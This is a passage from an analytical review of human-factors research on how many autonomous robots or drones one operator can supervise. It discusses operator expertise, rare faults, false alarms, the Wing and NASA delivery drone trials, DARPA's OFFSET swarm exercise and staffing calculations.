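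Some research supports showing people more than a bare recommendation. In a military targeting simulation by Rovira and colleagues, imperfect automation harmed performance, and Coovert and colleagues attribute much of the harm to complacency and to people's lack of access to the raw information. They recommend displays that combine a recommendation with easy access to the data behind it, but note that looking up the data adds to the operator's workload. In one drone simulation, people whose alarms were often false spent more time checking the raw data and responded more slowly to every alarm.

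Operators who understand the robots better might need fewer decisions explained to them. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which Stubbs and colleagues tested software that helped people plan for exploration robots and supervised the less capable robots. People who used it understood the robots' abilities more accurately and explored more efficiently. But the software did much more than explain, so the better understanding may not be why they explored more efficiently.

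Training can also improve people's judgement. Beck and colleagues found that feedback on performance, combined with practice scenarios, made participants less likely to ignore an aid they knew to be better and less likely to misjudge how good it was. Operators can train before a shift, so unlike an explanation, training adds nothing to the time each robot needs.

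## How far simulator results carry over to working fleets

People who supervise robots for a living differ from volunteers in an experiment in more than their training. They work longer shifts and usually have fewer faults to deal with. They may supervise several kinds of robots, the robots may lose contact, and a mistake can injure someone. Some of these differences make laboratory estimates of fan-out too low and others make them too high, so no single correction can convert a simulator result into a staffing plan.

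### Novices and experienced operators

Many of the experiments on decision aids used students or other people new to the task. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared such people with experienced operators. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels. Five had substantial experience with the simulator or with robotics, 11 knew something about robotics but had never used the simulator, and 11 were novices.

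In each of four scenarios, the robot eventually ran into trouble, for example by getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. Participants could step in once, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording up to that moment, so any difference in when they stepped in came from the participants. The researchers then continued the simulation from each marked point to see how much more of the tunnels the robot would have explored.

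Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while experienced participants gave it time to free itself. With a novice's help, the robot did not explore significantly more than it did alone (p = .13), and some novices made it perform worse. The other two groups improved the robot's performance overall, but in one scenario the robot did best without help.

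Novices also reported the highest confidence, averaging 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for the middle group, although eight people gave no rating. An employer could not have identified the weaker operators by asking them how well they were doing.

The evidence on timing is better than the evidence on results. Both analyses treated each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people, and only five participants were experienced. The overall test of explored area gave p = .036, which is hard to reconcile with the p-values below .001 that Jiang and colleagues report for some pairs of groups.

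If novices do step in early, experiments with novices will underestimate fan-out. For the robot in the first worked example, an operator who always steps in after 200 seconds instead of 300 lowers the computed fan-out from 6 to 4.3, although the robot is equally capable in both cases.

Novices may also make alarms look more useful than they would be to experienced staff. Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help, but experienced people were more willing to step in unasked. Engineering students may be reasonable substitutes for experts in studies of timing, since the middle group waited about as long as the experienced one. They are less suitable for testing what people do next, because in one scenario both novices and the middle group directed the robot into a narrow tunnel that it could not easily get through.

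The experiment had only one robot, so it can't show how many more an expert could supervise. Experience also doesn't remove the limits. In Porat and colleagues' experiments, most of the military drone operators gave up on three drones with three different jobs.

### Rare faults and quiet hours

Experimenters need enough faults in a short session to have something to measure. MAUVE's busier session had 13 unexpected changes in half an hour, and few companies would deploy robots that needed attention that often.

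Rarer faults greatly increase the computed fan-out. If the same robot ran for five hours between faults, the formula would give a fan-out of 301. That is unrealistic because a storm or network failure can stop many robots in a working fleet in the same minute.

Rare faults also make the same alarm less trustworthy. Suppose an alarm catches 95 percent of faults and sounds falsely in 1 percent of the hours when a robot is working normally. In this invented example, the only difference between the two rows is how often robots fail:

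| Setting | Faults per 1,000 robot-hours | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 200 | 190 | 8 | 96% |
| Working fleet | 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |

Operators in the experiment would learn to trust the alarm, but those at work would find that about five out of six alarms were false, and many would probably stop responding promptly. A test with frequent faults can therefore exaggerate how well an alarm will work in service, even if the alarm is no worse there.

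Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied quieter work in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. They tested six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing in hour-long simulated shifts over the Dallas–Fort Worth area. The drones made their deliveries without help. The pilots watched a map of crewed aircraft, a weather report and a display of the drones, and had to pause all departures if an aircraft came too close or the weather turned bad.

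Each pilot had an average of 27 or 31 drones in the air in the first session and 76 in the second. One crewed aircraft approached early in the hour and two more appeared later. After about 52 minutes, the weather report changed to conditions in which the pilot should have paused departures.

Sensors worn by the pilots never showed signs of overload, and the pilots rated their workload as very low. They also answered more than 92 percent of questions about the situation correctly. A high score was easier to get because two of the three questions in each ten-minute period asked whether the pilot expected to change anything soon, and the right answer was nearly always no.

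The weather change was a harder test because pilots had to notice it and act. In the first session, four of the six answered wrongly when asked more than two minutes after the change, typically because they had not paused departures. Three were still wrong when asked more than five minutes after it. In the second session, which had many more drones, only one pilot got the later question wrong. Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice.

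The pilots missed the weather change when they had attention to spare, so a lower workload would not have helped them, but a simple alert might have. They may notice such changes sooner at work, because the simulator showed the weather as plain text on a slide instead of in their usual tools. But the simulator may also have made the change easier to notice, since most pilots had been told roughly when to expect a new report and the session lasted an hour, much less than a full shift.

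Short, busy experiments are likely to overestimate how many robots a person can reliably watch through a long, quiet shift. They may also underestimate the benefit of aids that draw attention to rare events, because participants who expect a fault every minute are already looking for one.

### Why 76 delivery drones were about as easy as 30

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets. Adams and colleagues concluded that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the study had only six pilots and all of them supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice. The result does show that some jobs get only slightly harder as the fleet grows.

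The researchers had expected this. Before comparing their predictions with the pilots' results, they modelled workload as

w = a(1 + r ln n)

where a is the workload from one drone, n is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. They set r to 0.5. The logarithm reflects the idea that people scan a large group more efficiently than they would check each drone in turn. Going from 29 drones to 76 raises the predicted workload by about 18 percent, whereas workload proportional to the number of drones would rise by about 160 percent. Even the gentler model predicted overload with both fleets, which the sensors did not confirm.

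The pilots' job explains most of this. They could pause departures for the whole operation with one command, and they did not help drones one at a time. Two-thirds of their glances at the displays went to the map of crewed aircraft, and adding delivery drones does not add crewed aircraft. The fan-out formula hardly applies to such a job, because no individual drone has an interaction time.

The pilots in the trial also did not have to communicate with staff at the launch sites, as they normally would, which probably made the job easier than it would be in service. According to DRONELIFE (2026), research from a working group's July 2025 meeting found that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did.

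*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* describes a related disagreement. It summarizes earlier research as showing that workload and situation awareness generally depend on the number of aircraft, but it also reports a NASA working group's suggestion that the important factor is the number of exceptions that need a person. Both can be true, because if every drone is equally likely to need help, doubling the fleet doubles the number of exceptions. A larger fleet is harder to supervise unless the number of exceptions is independent of fleet size, as with the crewed aircraft in the Wing trial.

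Unusual events can be hard to handle even with a small fleet. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulation in which pilots could supervise four aircraft but did worse when they had to avoid other air traffic, especially when two aircraft arrived at once from distant places. Pilots supervising the larger Wing fleet also looked around more when two crewed aircraft were far apart.

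### NASA's test with twelve drones

NASA has tested a job in which pilots do have to deal with individual drones. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022), each pilot supervised 12 simulated delivery drones. Parts of the airspace closed without warning, and the pilot had to reroute every affected drone around them.

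Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson describe the design in more detail in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*. Twelve pilots each completed four 15-minute trials, but because of changes to the scenarios, the analysis included only the last ten pilots' data. Every trial had two closures, each affecting either two or four drones. In half the trials, a message offered new routes for all the affected drones, and in the other half, pilots worked out the routes themselves.

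With the suggested routes, pilots responded faster, chose more efficient detours and reported a significantly lower workload. But they nearly always avoided the closed airspace without the suggestions too, so the aid didn't make this part of the work measurably safer. It might have allowed pilots to supervise more drones, but the experiment didn't test this because every pilot had 12.

The suggestions also had a known flaw: they did not account for terrain, so the pilot also had to change the altitude for a quarter of the affected drones. Conflicts with the terrain led to several new routes per drone, when one was usually enough. A planner that solves only part of a problem can leave the operator with extra checking.

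The pandemic also made the task less like real work, because pilots had to watch a video feed and tell a researcher what to do instead of using the controls themselves. Describing a detour aloud probably takes longer than drawing it, which may have exaggerated the time saved by ready-made routes. The researcher also did part of the work, so pilots' workload ratings may be too low in both conditions.

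Chandarana and colleagues then tried to predict whether a pilot's workload rating would be above or below the median. The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict ratings of mental demand, effort, time pressure and frustration. The predictions were right about 64 to 76 percent of the time, compared with roughly 50 percent for guessing. They would probably be less accurate for new pilots, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations of measurements from only ten people. Still, the result fits the idea that regaining an understanding of a drone's situation is a large part of the work.

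A supervisor who has to communicate more may be able to handle fewer robots. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation in which one person supervised only three aircraft while talking directly to air traffic controllers. The article lists the measures, including response times and workload, but gives no results. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) told industry in *Multi-UAS HITL* that the number of aircraft a person can supervise depends largely on the automation and the task's other demands.

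### One commander and about 100 robots

The largest numbers come from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*, the agency envisioned small infantry units using large teams of air and ground robots in cities. The programme's final exercise took place in November 2021 in a military training town at Fort Campbell.

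In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm. On the main test days, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and added 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the robots moving through a miniature town.

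Before a mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases, and the commander started each phase when conditions were right. In one phase, groups of drones might photograph the outsides of buildings. The commander could also order a search of a particular building. Software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries could hand over their tasks and fly home.

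In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. This is the approach of Playbook and RoboFlag on a much larger scale. The commander could still direct individual robots, for example by nudging one that had been blocked for too long, but this took more effort.

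To estimate workload, the researchers recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Every five seconds, software turned these measurements into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload:

| Period | Estimates | In overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
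| 16 November, after most visitors had left | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift with network failures | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |

The overall workload figure is approximate. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. Using the same average throughout would hide moments when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter also kept failing, and some speech data were missing. Stress caused an error in the other direction by raising the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which made their physical workload look higher than it was.

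The timing of the overload is more informative than the average, because it shows that 30 robots with a fault in the system were harder to manage than 100 that were working. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, when the mobile network had failed and the commander was trying to get commands through to 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

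### Why 100 can't be compared with six

People in RESCU did best with four to six robots, but they had to direct each one separately. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, explain the difference by how the operator's effort grows. It rises in proportion to the number of robots if they are independent, and faster if the operator has to coordinate them closely.

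A group command saves much of the time needed to instruct robots individually. If each instruction takes 20 seconds, directing six robots separately takes two minutes and directing 100 takes more than half an hour. A group instruction takes 20 seconds whether it goes to six robots or 100. But if five of the 100 get stuck and need individual help, the operator must again deal with robots one at a time.

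The two tasks also differed in how much losing a robot mattered, and operators can supervise more robots if they can ignore lost ones. In RESCU, each robot left in the building reduced the score by a point, while the OFFSET swarm was large partly so that it could continue after losing many vehicles to the mock enemy.

Even the number 100 is not directly comparable between simulators and working fleets. On 16 November, 74 different real vehicles took part during the first 35 minutes, but they were not all active at once, because many dropped out soon after launch and went out again later. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed commands to the vehicles. Both commanders had also worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system.

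The exercise shows that a highly trained person could direct a swarm of this size with enough support. It doesn't show that 100 robots achieved more than 50 would have, because the researchers did not compare mission results for swarms of different sizes. The same applies to the other OFFSET team. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled that team's 174 vehicles (84 in the air and 90 on the ground).

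### Failed links, mixed robots and real consequences

Most simulators give the operator a perfect connection to every robot. In OFFSET, vehicles lost contact when something blocked their line of sight to the base station. During the shift on 17 November, the commander's display stopped receiving the vehicles' positions just after a launch in strong wind. Some of the older drones began falling from the sky, and the commander could not start recalling the rest until the data returned.

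A robot that is out of contact can't take commands, so simulators with perfect links tend to overestimate fan-out. They may also overestimate the value of alarms, since a robot with no connection can't send one. Operators need to tell a robot that is working normally from one that has gone silent. The OFFSET display let them do this by showing whether each vehicle's data were up to date. Robots that can safely continue alone become more valuable when links are poor, because they don't all need help during an outage.

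Experiments with identical robots will also tend to overestimate fan-out for mixed fleets, because their operators don't have to remember what each robot can do. The OFFSET software removed much of this burden by choosing vehicles with the right equipment. But on the last day, the commanders had to select simulated vehicles by hand and avoid real ones that were not supposed to move, which both commanders found stressful. Software that matches robots to tasks may help more in a mixed fleet than in an experiment with identical robots.

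Pressure also changes how people supervise. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander rated their own stress at about 84 out of 100. Commanders normally waited for blocked vehicles to free themselves, but this time the commander issued commands sooner to get the swarm moving. Stepping in early shortens neglect time, so experiments in which mistakes only lose points may overestimate fan-out for work where people feel more is at stake.

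The effect of pressure on an aid's value is less clear. The advice from Rosenfeld and colleagues' aid helped most with real robots, but wrong advice does more damage when someone could get hurt as a result.

Half-hour sessions are also mostly too short to show the effects of fatigue. On both 16 and 17 November, the commander's fatigue rating rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 over about two hours. The team was working days of more than 13 hours, often in the cold, so a typical control room should be less tiring. Still, the ratings suggest that a fleet someone can manage for 15 minutes may be too large to manage for an afternoon.

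### Robots per employee and robots per operator

A company's staffing ratio usually measures something different from fan-out. The company may divide the number of robots in its whole fleet by the number of employees on shift, even if each employee helps only one robot at a time and ignores the rest until they request help.

Suppose a company has 600 robots, and each needs two minutes of help about every two hours. That makes roughly 300 requests an hour, or ten hours of work each hour. Fifteen employees, one for every 40 robots, could handle it while staying busy about two-thirds of the time, just under the 70 percent threshold.

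Sharing requests among employees makes this ratio much easier to achieve. A robot would wait about three minutes for help on average if each employee were responsible for a fixed group of 40 robots, but only about two seconds if any free employee could answer any robot. The workload is the same, but with sharing, a robot doesn't have to wait for one particular person while others are free. Both figures assume that faults occur at random and that some take much longer to fix than others.

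But the employee who answers has not been watching the robot and may need longer to understand the problem. If that adds 30 seconds to each request, the 15 employees will be busy 83 percent of the time, well above the threshold. An aid that quickly shows what the robot was doing before it stopped could be more useful here than one that chooses which robot to help next.

The ratio of robots to people also depends on which employees a company counts. OFFSET had one swarm commander, but leaving out the people who changed batteries and watched for danger would be misleading. The Coventry recommendation of five vehicles per person did not count the separate remote operators. A robotaxi company whose cars call for help could report a much higher ratio without contradicting that recommendation, because its staff would not have to watch traffic continuously.

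Differences in pilots' tasks matter for regulation as well as staffing. A limit on drones per pilot would apply equally to Wing's pilots, who mainly watched the airspace, and NASA's, who had to reroute individual drones. DRONELIFE reports that the working group planned papers on gaps in US drone policy and on simulation tools for checking the safety of such operations before certification. Any simulations regulators rely on need to include rare faults, communication duties and several failures at once.

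The Wing trial and the OFFSET study are closer to working conditions than most experiments, but neither compared operators with and without a decision aid. NASA researchers have made that comparison in simulators. Sadler and colleagues tested an aid that suggested routes, and Pradhan, Keeler and colleagues (2024) ran an exploratory study of an assistant for drones that monitor wildfires.

A company could test an aid in a working fleet by switching it on for randomly chosen shifts and recording waiting times, repair times and errors. If working without the aid would be unsafe, the company could compare two versions of it instead. To learn about fan-out, the company would also have to vary the number of robots per employee, starting with small changes and keeping extra staff ready to take over.
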